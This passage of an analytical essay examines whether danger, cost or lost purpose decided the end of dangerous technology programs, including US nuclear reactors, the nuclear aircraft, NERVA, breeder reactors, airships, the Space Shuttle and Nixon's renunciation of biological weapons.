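Utilities may have run short of money or found coal cheaper partly because safety rules had made reactors so expensive. If so, danger was an indirect cause of many of the cancellations attributed to finance or lost cost advantage.

As larger reactors entered service, safety problems emerged that designers had not foreseen. Regulators wrote new rules and applied many of them to reactors already under construction. Complying was especially expensive because, according to Koomey, builders had started many reactors with as little as 10% of the design complete.

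The new requirements called for more materials and labor. The Office of Technology Assessment reports that builders replaced simple pipe supports costing several hundred dollars with shock-absorbing ones costing many thousands, so that the pipes would survive an earthquake. Extra inspections and paperwork made a reactor's steel supports two to three times as expensive as steel of the same quality for other buildings. Manual labor rose from 3.5 hours per kilowatt of capacity for a plant begun in 1967 to 21.6 hours for plants due between 1982 and 1985.

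Construction also took longer. Reactors permitted in the mid-1960s took about 60 months to build, while those permitted between 1971 and 1974 took an average of 120. Coal plants took about 60 months throughout. Delays added interest costs and forced utilities to forecast demand further ahead, just as demand was becoming harder to predict. In one of the office's examples, taking 12 years instead of 8 to build an identical reactor raises its cost by about 14% after inflation.

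Rising costs weakened the case for building reactors. After inflation, nuclear plants due in the 1980s cost more than five times as much as those completed in 1971, while the cost of coal plants rose about threefold. By 1984 a typical new reactor would probably have produced more expensive electricity than a typical coal plant. An accident could also cost the owner several billion dollars, and insurance would cover only a fraction of that, so managers and lenders had reason to fear reactors even without new rules.

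Some of the delay was unrelated to safety. Utilities that were short of money or customers deliberately slowed construction, which raised the final cost. But among the reactors approved between 1971 and 1974, those without long deliberate delays took only about ten months less to build than the others, so deliberate delay explains only a small part of the increase in construction time.

### How much of the increase came from safety rules

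Researchers agree that safety rules raised the cost of reactors, but they have not found a reliable way to measure by how much. Montgomery and Quirk, writing the year before the Three Mile Island accident, concluded that bottlenecks among builders, suppliers and regulators caused most of the increase before 1970, and that safety, environmental and antitrust reviews were the main cause afterward. They relied on the industry's history because they thought the data were too poor for sophisticated statistical models. They also grouped safety reviews with antitrust reviews, which have nothing to do with danger, so their conclusion does not show how much of the increase came from safety concerns.

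They also warned that the reported costs of some early plants were far below the true ones, because manufacturers sold 13 plants at fixed prices in the mid-1960s and absorbed the overruns. Comparisons that start with those plants exaggerate the later increase in costs.

The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) covered reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. In 1982 dollars, the cost rose from about $700 per kilowatt for the earliest to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974 and 1975. About 75% of the increase came from using more labor, materials and equipment, so delay and interest cannot directly explain most of it. But the agency had no direct measure of regulation. It found that reactors that took longer to build cost more, but the extra time could reflect design changes, safety retrofits or unproductive labor. Utilities that managed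 their own construction had lower costs, which suggests that management also mattered.

Some recent writers put more of the blame on regulation. In the AEI essay, Pielke calls new rules imposed during construction the best-documented cause of the increase. He cites a 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, which compared reactors finished before the accident with those under construction at the time and finished later. The later group's median cost was 2.8 times as high, even without interest, and its reactors took 2.2 times as long to build. In the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* (2024), Nordhaus charges that progressive supporters of nuclear power do not want to reform regulation and so deny that it had a significant effect.

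The 2.8 figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Many reactors finished after the accident were late for other reasons, and late reactors tend to be expensive. The Office of Technology Assessment had already noted this problem with grouping by completion date. Costs had also been rising before the accident, so the later group would probably have cost more anyway. Koomey adds that costs rose in France, Germany and the United Kingdom without a comparable accident. But those countries may have tightened their own safety rules, so the comparison is better evidence against blaming the accident than against blaming regulation.

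In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) broke down the cost of a standard reactor design to try to separate the causes of its increase. They found that 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings. They also modeled the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material from escaping. Its cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they attributed about 30% of that increase to inspectors and other safety staff interrupting or slowing the work.

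Most of the remaining increase came from redesign and from a fall in productivity that the researchers did not attribute directly to regulation. Interviews with workers suggested that they were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, mainly because of missing tools and materials, crowded work areas and clashing schedules.

The 30% figure could understate the effect of safety, because the model counts some safety improvements as research and development. One example is a much thicker steel shell, which is part of a design that needs less help from operators to cool the reactor in an emergency. The figure is also weak evidence about whole reactors in the 1970s, because the direct cost of the containment building was only 3% to 4% of a plant's total cost, and about 80% of the increase in the building's cost came after 1987.

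Costs also varied too much between plants for federal rules to explain them fully. Among reactors due in the 1980s, Duke Power's McGuire plant cost about $840 per kilowatt and Long Island Lighting's Shoreham about $3,500, although the same federal agency regulated both. Higher wages and shorter building seasons in the Northeast explain only part of the gap. Canterbery warns in *Cost savings from nuclear regulatory reform* that researchers can mistake the effects of bad management, such as having to tear out and redo faulty work, for the effects of regulation.

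As a rough calculation, suppose that nuclear and coal plants both began at a cost of 100, and that nuclear rose to 500 and coal to 300. Without safety rules, reactors would have kept pace with coal only if those rules accounted for half of the 400-point nuclear increase. If the rules accounted for 30%, reactors without them would still have reached 380, though some might have survived at that price because their fuel was cheaper than coal.

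At least some of the extra cost may have paid for greater safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that a 1% longer wait for an operating license was associated with 0.4% fewer minor safety incidents per month, though this is only a correlation.

### Which reactors would have survived

Utilities would probably have cancelled many of these reactors even if they had been perfectly safe. Electricity demand was growing more slowly, which reduced the need for every kind of power plant, and utilities cancelled 39 coal, oil and gas units in the same years. But they continued to plan coal plants after they stopped ordering reactors. They planned to complete about 43 gigawatts of coal capacity between 1988 and 1991, compared with 11 gigawatts of nuclear. The higher costs and longer construction times of reactors can explain this difference better than slow demand, which cannot account for it, and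 safety rules contributed to both. Without the danger and the resulting rules, utilities would probably have kept some of the reactors, particularly where they still burned expensive oil.

Utilities rarely gave up reactors that were affordable and needed, even though these were as dangerous as the ones they cancelled. By the end of 1982 they had cancelled 100 of the 251 reactors they had ordered, and many of the other 151 were already running. Physics Today reported in 2022 that the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island restarted in 1985 and supplied power until 2019. Nuclear plants still provided about 20% of American electricity that year, so the country never abandoned the technology. Even California's law exempted reactors already under construction.

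The case gives some support to the view that danger matters when a technology is already expensive or unnecessary, although here danger was also one reason for the expense. It gives little support to the view that danger alone can end a useful technology. For some reactors, the cost of safety rules was probably decisive in combination with slow demand and scarce capital, but the records do not show how many.

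Reactors remain expensive to build. According to Rhodium Group's *Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025), the last two to open, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost over $16 billion more than planned and were seven years late. But the federal government wants more of them. The Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) reports that the second Trump administration has made approving and building reactors quickly a very high priority. *Nuclear power's new rule book* (Joslin, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) describes how courts, Congress and the administration are rewriting the licensing rules. This is consistent with the government accepting more nuclear risk when it wants the power more, although newer designs may also have reduced the risk.

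## Nuclear aircraft, airships, the Space Shuttle and breeder reactors: what decided their end

Dozens of American utilities cancelled reactors, for overlapping reasons. A single government program is easier to examine because it had one main sponsor and officials usually recorded why they ended it. The programs below were all dangerous, so we can ask whether a safe version of each would have ended anyway, and whether a cheap and useful version would have survived.

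### The nuclear-powered aircraft

Between 1946 and 1961, the US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission tried to develop a military aircraft powered by a nuclear reactor, which could have stayed in the air far longer than one that burned fuel. According to GAO's *Review of Manned Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion Program* (1963), the effort cost about $1,040 million in total, but they never built a prototype or flew an aircraft on nuclear power.

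The main danger to the public was that a crash would release radioactive material. In 1952 the Commission agreed to let the Air Force test the aircraft at its remote reactor station in Idaho. But in 1957 a Defense Department study group advised against building a runway there, and a committee on hazards concluded that test flights would need a base on a coast or an island. In December 1958 the commissioners voted unanimously to keep the flights away from all the Commission's sites. The Air Force had already spent about $780,000 on plans for the Idaho base. The Commission's general manager later told GAO that the potential risks outweighed this expense.

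The program continued for another 27 months. In February 1960 the Pentagon's research director still planned to fly one of two competing engines in the mid-1960s. He expected studies of the radiation hazard to help him choose a base, but did not treat the hazard as a reason not to fly.

The aircraft's military purpose was much less secure. In 1956 the Air Force cancelled the bomber meant to use the engine because the engine's predicted performance was too poor. In June 1959 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that they saw considerable potential in nuclear aircraft but could not yet define a military requirement for one. A month later the research director reported that engineers were at least four years from an engine that could "just barely fly", and that the armed forces could not depend on such an aircraft before about 1970. Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy wanted a nuclear aircraft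 to fly sooner, partly to increase the world's confidence in American science.

President Kennedy ended the nuclear aircraft program on March 28, 1961, in a message to Congress on the defense budget. He wrote that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote possibility after nearly 15 years and about $1 billion, and that a first experimental flight would cost at least $1 billion more. He did not mention radiation or crashes. He proposed continuing research on high-performance reactors, so he was not abandoning the underlying technology.

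Kennedy's message also allows a rough comparison with a safer aircraft, the B-70, a supersonic bomber that burned ordinary fuel. He cut that program back to a few prototypes, explaining that missiles would do much of the same work at a far lower price. Unlike the nuclear aircraft, the B-70 survived as an experiment, but it was still abandoned as a weapon even though it had no reactor.

A president might prefer not to draw attention to a danger his government had created, but the main contractor, General Electric, did not blame danger either. Within days, it disputed Kennedy's claims about the aircraft's cost and prospects, according to a newspaper report reproduced in LA Daily Mirror's *Kennedy Kills Project to Build Atomic Airplane* (2011). In a later report, quoted in a student paper at the University of Wisconsin, the company concluded that the program ended mainly because the military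 had no specific requirement for the aircraft. General Electric's explanation is not neutral, since the company had no wish to call its engine dangerous or useless, but it is consistent with the Pentagon's internal correspondence.

The government would therefore probably have ended the program even if a crash had posed no danger to the public. Danger to the crew is harder to separate from the decision, because a reactor on an aircraft needs heavy shielding to protect them. In 1959 the Atomic Energy Commission listed the size and weight of the shield as a drawback of General Electric's engine. A reactor that gave off no radiation could have powered a lighter and more useful aircraft. The radiation hazard thus reduced performance, much as the hazards of power reactors raised their cost.

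### The nuclear rocket

NERVA was a nuclear rocket engine that NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission developed for long space missions. It heated hydrogen in a reactor and expelled it. The government spent about $1.4 billion on nuclear rockets between 1955 and January 1973, when the Nixon administration ended the program.

Ground tests in Nevada released some radioactive material into the air, and a launch accident could have released more. In 1965 engineers deliberately destroyed a reactor there to study the effects of such an accident. The program continued for eight more years.

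NERVA is a clearer case of a lost mission than the nuclear aircraft because the engine worked well. It passed its main ground tests in 1969. But its most important purpose was to carry people to Mars, and President Nixon declined to commit the country to going. NASA also stopped producing the Saturn V, the rocket that was to lift the engine into space. By 1973 no approved mission needed the engine.

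Even a safe version of the NERVA nuclear rocket would almost certainly have been cancelled, because it would have had no mission. If the government had still planned to send people to Mars, it would probably have kept NERVA despite the danger. The second conclusion is less certain because NERVA never flew. The public had little reason to object to a reactor in the Nevada desert, but might have objected to launching one from Florida.

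### Clinch River: the danger

A breeder reactor produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes by converting a common form of uranium into plutonium. In the early 1970s the US government began planning a demonstration breeder at Clinch River in Tennessee. It expected demand for electricity to keep growing quickly and uranium to become scarce.

Plutonium can also be used to make nuclear weapons, so if the world relied on breeders, many more states and terrorist groups would have a chance to obtain bomb material. Breeders of this type also carry a risk of accidents, because their coolant, liquid sodium, burns in air and reacts violently with water.

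President Carter tried to stop the project because plutonium can be used in nuclear weapons. On April 7, 1977, he indefinitely deferred the commercial recycling of plutonium and postponed the commercial use of breeders (Carter 1977, *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review*). He put the danger of proliferation first, but also cited "strong scientific and economic evidence" for these decisions.

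The private advice Carter received also combined danger with need. *Memorandum From the President's Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Carter* recommended deferring construction indefinitely but finishing the design. Schlesinger assumed the country would have 400,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by about 2000. It would then need the existing breeder program if it had only 1.8 million tons of uranium, but could wait until about 2010 if it had 3.7 million tons and electricity demand grew slowly after 2000. The country had less than 100,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity in 2000, so the need was even weaker than his most relaxed scenario implied.

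Proliferation nevertheless seems to have been Carter's main reason. He had campaigned on it, and a historical study, *Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy*, describes his concern as genuine. In 1978 The Harvard Crimson's *Breeder Politics* observed that he had played down the economic arguments against Clinch River and relied on the danger of proliferation, an argument its writer found far more compelling. If Carter could have ended the project alone, it might now be a good example of a government abandoning a technology mainly because of its danger, although the government did not urgently need the technology.

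Congress kept funding the Clinch River breeder reactor, and by May 1979 it had been in a stalemate with the president for two years, according to GAO's *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1979). GAO listed Carter's reasons for opposing the project as proliferation, a smaller need for breeders, and the project's large cost, small size and outdated technology. Carter also began to put more emphasis on money. In his later *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Statement* (American Presidency Project), he warned against rushing toward a "plutonium economy", but he also complained that the project was costing $15 million a month and would waste another $1.5 billion.

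### Clinch River: the price

Ronald Reagan supported the reactor when he became president in 1981, so its opponents could no longer rely on the White House, but they were gaining votes in Congress.

| Date | Who voted | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1981 | House Science and Technology Committee | 22–18 | Rejected $254 million for 1982 |
| November 4, 1981 | Senate | 48–46 | Kept the project |
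| December 1982 | Senate | 49–48 | Restored money that the House had removed |
| October 26, 1983 | Senate | 56–40 | Rejected $1.5 billion to finish the reactor |

Opponents of the breeder project had different reasons. The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel kills funds for US breeder reactor* reports that conservatives in the House committee saw the project as a costly boondoggle. Environmentalists emphasized plutonium. In testimony on the 1982 budget, archived by the Federation of American Scientists, an adviser to the Department of Energy called breeders a "very dangerous technology" that would cost nearly $20 billion to develop commercially.

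The cost estimate for Clinch River had risen about ninefold. In 1971 it was $400 million, and the nuclear industry was to pay more than half. The estimate rose to $700 million a year later, $3.2 billion by 1981 and $3.6 billion by 1983, when an internal government study predicted another $300 million. The industry's pledge had meanwhile shrunk to 3% of the cost, according to *Clinch River Nuclear Breeder Reactor*, a page by the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental campaign group. The government had spent about $1.5 billion by October 1983.

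In 1982 Congress told the Department of Energy to find more private money for the reactor. The department proposed that private investors supply 40% of the remaining construction cost, but the government would guarantee most of this investment. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the plan would cost taxpayers almost $250 million more than if the government paid for the reactor itself. Senator James McClure, who supported the project, replied that the plan would save $59 million under different assumptions about who bought the electricity.

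The Senate debate of October 26, 1983 (Congressional Record, 1983) is the best evidence of what finally changed. Senator Gordon Humphrey, a conservative Republican, led the opposition to the Clinch River breeder reactor. He argued that the country had plenty of uranium and would not need commercial breeders for decades, and he quoted the Heritage Foundation and the Wall Street Journal on the project's cost. The slowdown in electricity demand that hurt ordinary reactors had also weakened the case for the breeder. Humphrey assured other senators that the rest of the government's breeder research would continue, and said that he and most other opponents of Clinch River supported it.

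Senator Roger Jepsen had voted for the project in 1982, when it survived by a single vote, because the energy secretary had assured him that private financing was in hand. He now changed his vote because the government was still guaranteeing more than $1 billion. His is the clearest individual case of cost deciding a vote, because he said that the country needed the technology, "but not at this price."

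Danger played a small part in the debate. McClure remarked that proliferation had not come up much, then argued that breeders could help by burning plutonium from dismantled weapons. That morning, Senator William Proxmire had warned that terrorists might build a nuclear bomb with a little plutonium, but he was speaking about the bombing of American troops in Beirut three days earlier, not about Clinch River.

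The debate also supports Cohen and Noll's account of the project as pork-barrel spending. An article that Humphrey put in the record described efforts to win votes from black members of the House. A California congressman wanted $150 million in contracts for minority-owned firms, while the Department of Energy was offering $100 million. Reagan made a more principled case, writing to McClure that finishing the reactor would cost about as much as eight days of imported oil.

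The 1983 vote suggests that danger was not the main reason Congress ended the project. Carter had objected to it on those grounds for four years but could not stop it, and Congress then ended it under a president who supported it. The amount of plutonium it would produce and the danger of proliferation had changed little in between. Copulos (1983), writing for the Heritage Foundation, counted Clinch River among a series of government energy projects being abandoned because they were economically unworkable.

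But Carter's objections may have mattered indirectly. The League of Conservation Voters noted that by November 1981 the government had spent more than $1 billion without starting construction. McClure blamed the delays on lawsuits and government inaction. Without Carter's opposition, the reactor might have been nearly finished by 1983, and Congress would have saved less by cancelling it. Concern about danger may have been a deciding reason, because it delayed the project until its high cost and weak purpose were obvious.

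This explanation is plausible but hard to test. Cohen told Michaud that the assumptions behind the breeder program had failed by 1975, two years before Carter took office. France and Germany also gave up large breeders they had finished building, so completing Clinch River might only have postponed its end.

### Airships after R101 and the Hindenburg

Disasters make it easier to see how governments respond to danger, because a hazard that was mostly imagined becomes real. If danger alone decided whether programs survived, we would expect them to end soon after their worst accidents, even when nothing else had changed.

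Britain's airship program comes close to this. The government started it in 1924 to carry passengers and mail to India, Canada and other parts of the empire, and spent roughly £2 million on it. On October 5, 1930, the airship R101 crashed in France on its way to India, and its hydrogen caught fire. The accident killed 48 of the 54 people on board, including the air minister, the program's main political supporter.

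The government did not end the program immediately. Britain had a second airship, the R100, which had flown to Canada and back that summer, and officials considered refitting it for more tests. In November 1931, 13 months after the crash, they decided to sell it for scrap. By then Britain was in a financial crisis and the government was making severe cuts. Airplanes had also begun to take over the mission. Imperial Airways had been flying to India since 1929.

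The crash probably determined when the program ended, and may have been a deciding reason for ending it. A safe airship would have been easier to defend in 1931, but it would still have been expensive and would soon have had to compete with better airplanes. The government might have kept an airship as dangerous as the one that crashed if it had been cheap and much faster than the alternatives, since the airplanes of the time were also dangerous. The case fits the view that it took both danger and cost to end the program at least as well as the view that danger alone was enough.

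Germany's airships had a stronger commercial record. The Zeppelin company had carried paying passengers since before the First World War without killing any. Then, on May 6, 1937, the Hindenburg burned while landing in New Jersey, killing 35 people on board and one on the ground. Germany stopped carrying paying passengers in hydrogen airships almost at once and never resumed. The danger seems to have been the deciding reason passenger service ended.

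But Germany continued its airship program after the Hindenburg disaster. It finished the Hindenburg's sister ship, the Graf Zeppelin II, and hoped to fill it with helium, which does not burn. The United States controlled nearly all of the world's helium and refused to sell Germany any in 1938 because Germany might use the airship for war. The Graf Zeppelin II therefore made its flights, about 30 in all, with hydrogen, including missions to spy on British radar. In 1940, almost three years after the disaster, Hermann Göring ordered the remaining airships scrapped for their aluminum.

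Germany's airships are unusually good evidence on the roles of both danger and usefulness. Germany wanted to operate safe airships, so it would probably have resumed passenger flights if it had obtained helium. It also kept flying a dangerous hydrogen airship when that was militarily useful and carried no paying passengers. The war then ended the program, and by then flying boats had begun to carry passengers across the Atlantic much faster.

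### The Space Shuttle

NASA's Space Shuttle had two fatal accidents in 135 flights. Challenger broke apart after launch in January 1986 and Columbia broke apart on its return in February 2003. All seven astronauts aboard died in each accident. NASA flew 110 more missions after Challenger and 22 after Columbia before ending the program in July 2011.

The Shuttle program survived the Challenger accident, even though the Reagan administration soon stopped using it to launch most commercial satellites and the military moved many of its own to other rockets. In 1993, Weidenbaum's *A New Technology Policy for the United States* described the Shuttle as "still seeking to define its mission." Cohen complained that NASA had taken money from space science to pay for the Shuttle's cost overruns, and the program ultimately cost roughly $200 billion in 2010 dollars. But the United States had no other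 way to launch astronauts, and NASA needed the Shuttle to build a space station.

After Columbia, by contrast, the International Space Station was partly built, and Russian spacecraft could carry its crews. The board that investigated the accident did not consider the Shuttle inherently unsafe, but urged the country to replace it as soon as possible. The board also recommended that NASA recertify the Shuttle before flying it beyond 2010, and recertification would have been a large and expensive task.

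In January 2004 President George W. Bush announced that the Shuttle would retire in 2010, after it had finished the International Space Station. Retiring it then suited his concern for safety and would also free money for his plan to send astronauts back to the Moon, since the Shuttle was using about a quarter of NASA's budget. All but one of the 22 remaining flights went to the station, which suggests that the government was willing to accept the danger as long as it needed the Shuttle for something important.

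The exception was a flight to repair the Hubble Space Telescope. NASA cancelled it in January 2004 because astronauts in a damaged Shuttle could not have sheltered at the space station. After many scientists objected, a new administrator reinstated it in 2006, and the crew flew in 2009 with a second Shuttle ready to rescue them. The basic danger was the same, but NASA had found a way to reduce it, and the new administrator gave more weight to the telescope.

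It is unclear whether a perfectly safe Shuttle would have retired in 2011. Bush would still have needed money for the Moon program, but Congress and the contractors would have had a much stronger case for keeping the Shuttle. The decision to retire it probably would not have come when it did without the Columbia accident, but the completion of the space station and the Shuttle's cost better explain why the government carried it out.

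### Monju

Japan kept its breeder even longer after an accident. The Monju reactor started up in 1994 and was meant to help Japan, which has almost no uranium, make its own nuclear fuel. In December 1995 several hundred kilograms of sodium leaked from a pipe and caught fire. The sodium was not radioactive and nobody was hurt, but the operator caused a scandal by hiding video footage of the damage.

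The government decided to close Monju on December 21, 2016, 21 years after the fire. The reactor had run for only a few months in that time. It restarted in May 2010 but stopped again that August, after a three-ton piece of equipment fell into the reactor vessel. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Japan created a stricter nuclear regulator, which found that Monju's operator had failed to inspect thousands of components. In 2015 the regulator told the government to find a new operator, but the government could not.

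By 2016 Japan had spent about 1 trillion yen on the Monju breeder reactor, and the government estimated that restarting it would take another eight years and at least 540 billion yen. The government abandoned Monju but announced that it would continue to develop fast reactors and recycle plutonium. This suggests that it did not consider breeders in general too dangerous.

Safety still mattered a great deal. A safe and well-run Monju would have operated for most of those 21 years and would not have needed the expensive upgrades. But the government tolerated the danger for two decades and stopped only after the regulator's demands had made the reactor nearly impossible to restart at a reasonable price. The danger clearly contributed to Monju's end by raising its cost, although much of that danger came from poor management rather than from breeder technology itself.

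### Superphénix and Kalkar

France and West Germany also built large breeders, and licensing disputes kept both reactors idle for years. The operator of an idle plant still has to pay staff and keep the sodium hot enough to stay liquid, so refusing a licence on safety grounds soon becomes expensive.

France's Superphénix began supplying electricity in 1986. It suffered a sodium leak and other faults, and in 1991 France's highest administrative court cancelled its permission to operate. The government then demanded better protection against sodium fires, and the reactor did not restart until 1994. By one widely quoted count, Superphénix was idle for about 66 months for legal and administrative reasons and 25 months for repairs, and operated for 53 months.

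A French court cancelled the new licence of the Superphénix reactor in February 1997 on legal grounds. That June, Prime Minister Lionel Jospin announced that France would abandon the reactor, citing its excessive cost. State auditors had estimated the total at 60 billion francs, including dismantling. Uranium was cheap, so France did not need to breed plutonium.

Jospin's stated reason may not have been the deciding one. He had just won an election in alliance with the Greens, who opposed nuclear power and had made closing Superphénix a condition of their support. The reactor had run well in 1996, and defenders argued that France had already paid most of the cost and could now sell the electricity. A government that cared only about the remaining costs might have kept it. If the Greens' fear of the reactor decided the matter, then the government closed it because of its perceived danger,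 but did so to keep a coalition agreement rather than on its own assessment of the risk.

France kept Phénix, a smaller and older breeder that also used plutonium and sodium, running until 2009 for research on nuclear waste. The government therefore did not consider the hazards of breeders unacceptable in themselves, though a smaller reactor contains less plutonium and sodium that could escape.

West Germany finished building its breeder at Kalkar in 1985 but never loaded it with fuel. The federal government supported the project, but the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, which was responsible for licensing it, refused the final permit. The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 made opponents more determined. Keeping the idle plant ready cost roughly 100 million marks a year. The federal government and the companies involved gave up in March 1991, after spending about 7 billion marks, and the research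 minister publicly blamed the state.

Kalkar is the best evidence in this group that danger can decide a project's end. The plant was complete, so the construction money could not be recovered, and if nobody had worried about the reactor's safety, it would probably have received its permit and operated for at least a few years. But the state government that refused the permit had not paid most of the cost and would have received little of the benefit. In terms of the stopping rule, it gave the hazard a large weight and the benefit a small one, so its refusal does not show what the project's sponsor would have done.

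In May 1990 Germany's constitutional court confirmed that the federal government could give the state binding instructions on licensing. Ten months later the government ended the project instead of using that power to force it through. It might have fought on if it had badly needed the reactor, but uranium was plentiful, Germany had abandoned its own plant for recycling nuclear fuel, and utilities had no plans for a larger breeder.

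In the table below, "disputed" means that the evidence supports more than one plausible deciding reason. Costs are approximate and not adjusted for inflation unless the table states otherwise.

| Program | Hazard | Cost | State of the mission | Trigger | Deciding reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear aircraft, ended 1961 | Radiation to the crew, and to the public after a crash | $1.04 billion | No firm military requirement | Kennedy's budget review | Poor performance at a high price |
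| NERVA rocket, ended 1973 | Radioactive releases from tests or a launch accident | $1.4 billion, with earlier rocket work | Lost when Nixon declined to go to Mars | Budget cuts | Lost mission |
| Clinch River breeder, ended 1983 | Spread of plutonium, sodium fires | $1.5 billion spent of at least $3.6 billion | Weak, because uranium was plentiful and demand was growing slowly | Vote on a new financing plan | Cost and weak need; disputed, because Carter's objections to plutonium caused delay |
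| British airships, ended 1931 | Hydrogen fires and crashes | £2 million | Airplanes were taking over | R101 crash, 13 months earlier | Disputed: danger, the financial crisis, or both together |
| German airships, ended 1940 | Hydrogen fires | Not compared here | Passenger service had stopped, and airplanes were improving | Hindenburg fire, three years earlier | Danger for passenger flights; war and better aircraft for the rest |
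| Space Shuttle, ended 2011 | Death of the crew | $200 billion in 2010 dollars | Space station complete | Columbia accident, eight years earlier | Disputed: danger, cost, or the end of the main mission |
| Monju breeder, ended 2016 | Sodium fires, release of plutonium | 1 trillion yen | Weak, though Japan kept its plans for fast reactors | Regulator's demand for a new operator; the fire was 21 years earlier | Cost of meeting safety demands, after poor management |
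| Superphénix breeder, abandoned 1997 | Sodium fires, release of plutonium | 60 billion francs, including dismantling | Weak, because uranium was cheap | Election of a government that included the Greens | Disputed: cost or the Greens' opposition |
| Kalkar breeder, ended 1991 | Sodium fires, release of plutonium | 7 billion marks | Weak, with no larger breeder planned | State's refusal of a permit, hardened by Chernobyl | Disputed: danger as the state judged it, or the federal government's weak need |

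## Programs ended with danger as the stated reason

Kennedy, Jospin and Senator Humphrey each cited cost or weak need when arguing to end a dangerous program. Other officials have publicly cited danger, and their decisions are the most likely to show whether danger alone can end a useful program. The public was also alarmed about the American supersonic airliner and a plan to dig canals with nuclear explosions, and people often credit that alarm with ending both.

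### Nixon and biological weapons

The United States began developing biological weapons in 1942. By the late 1960s, the Army had filled bomblets and spray tanks with five kinds of microbe, including anthrax, and two toxins (poisons made by living organisms). On November 25, 1969, President Nixon renounced germ weapons, and the military later destroyed its stockpile. Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, gave danger as his reason, saying that germ warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause epidemics around the world.

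Cost can't explain the decision. In a top-secret summary written that October, National Security Council staff called the weapons relatively inexpensive. Replacing a year's losses from the stock of wheat rust, a crop disease, took 16 tons and cost $800,000. The technology hadn't failed either. The weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker describes tests from 1964 in *Biological warfare*, his review of a book about the program, published in Issues in Science and Technology. A jet sprayed live bacteria over the Pacific, upwind of caged monkeys. One cloud was 32 miles long and traveled more than 60 miles before it stopped being infectious.

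The officials who reviewed the program did not think the United States had much use for germ weapons, so Nixon's decision is not strong evidence that danger alone can make a state give up a cheap weapon that works. The council's staff concluded that lethal germs had "no clearly defined military utility." Their effects were hard to predict, and in an all-out war nuclear weapons would probably make them redundant. They were also a poor way to answer a germ attack, because the victim would need time to notice the attack and strike back, and the enemy would then need time to fall ill. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him making the same argument more bluntly, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed keeping a full capability.

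The staff did not mention global epidemics in their summary. They did call the weapons "relatively uncontrollable," but this made the weapons less useful as well as more dangerous, since an army can't rely on a weapon whose effects it can't confine. It is therefore hard to tell whether danger alone would have ended the program by asking if a safer version would have been kept, because a germ weapon that stayed where the Army put it would also have been more useful.

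Tucker goes further and calls Nixon's stated reasons false. He argues that the agents in the American arsenal could not have started a global epidemic, because none of them passed from person to person, and that field trials had shown they behaved fairly predictably. His claim about predictability conflicts with the staff's view that the weapons were unreliable. Perhaps officials knew less about the trials than the Army did, or held weapons to a higher standard.

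Nixon's officials reviewed chemical weapons alongside biological ones. The accident that drew the most attention was a 1968 Army test in Utah, in which nerve gas killed about 3,000 sheep. Yet Nixon kept the lethal chemical weapons, roughly 30,000 tons of agent, and promised only that the United States would not use them first. Officials could name a purpose for them. If an enemy used gas, a reply in kind would force the enemy's troops to fight in masks and protective clothing too. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), Nixon's formal order, even required officials to stop using the phrase "chemical and biological warfare" and refer to two separate programs. The comparison isn't perfect, since a small amount of germs could infect hundreds of square miles and gas could not. But if fear of accidents had decided the matter, chemical weapons would have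 been the more obvious ones to give up.

Nixon also renounced toxins, which cannot reproduce or spread from one victim to another. This suggests that he did not need the epidemic argument to give up a weapon. He left toxins out of his November announcement but renounced them in February 1970, after members of Congress complained about the omission.

### Protest and the fear of cheap weapons

Two other explanations fit the record better than epidemics, and danger has some part in both.

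The government was under political pressure. American forces were using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and thousands of scientists had petitioned President Johnson in 1967 about chemical and biological weapons. According to Wampler's guide to the declassified documents, *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001), Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for the review in April 1969 because he expected more criticism. Wright recounts in *Preventing a Biological Arms Race* that a Senate committee voted that summer to remove all $16 million for research on offensive chemical and biological weapons. She suggests that Nixon compromised by giving up the weapons with the least military value while keeping herbicides and tear gas for Vietnam. Danger partly motivated the protesters, but they also objected to the war and to the use of science for killing.

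The other explanation is that the United States feared imitation. Nuclear weapons are expensive, so few states could build them, but the council's staff thought almost any industrial country could produce germ weapons. If the United States helped make germ weapons normal and practical, dozens of weak countries might acquire a means of mass killing, and the United States would lose part of its advantage. Han Swyter, a former Pentagon adviser, made this argument at the National Academy of Sciences in October 1969, and Wright thinks it may have been decisive. Tucker also finds it plausible and suggests that Nixon wanted other countries to believe, wrongly, that the weapons were not worth having. But the council's staff expressed the same doubts about the weapons' value in a document meant to be secret from foreign governments, so those doubts were probably sincere.

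The fear that other countries would copy the American biological weapons program is a fear of danger, since it concerns the harm these weapons could do if they spread. But it could persuade Nixon only because the United States had nuclear weapons and would lose little by giving up biological ones. A country without nuclear weapons might have looked at the same facts and decided to keep its biological weapons.

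Danger therefore seems to have helped end the program, but the military hardly valued germ weapons. If the military had needed them, Nixon would probably have kept them, as he kept nuclear and chemical ones. The CIA did see a use for them. It had worked with the Army's germ laboratory on poisons for assassinations, and Wampler reports that it secretly kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in violation of the president's ban.

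### The Soviet Union made the opposite choice

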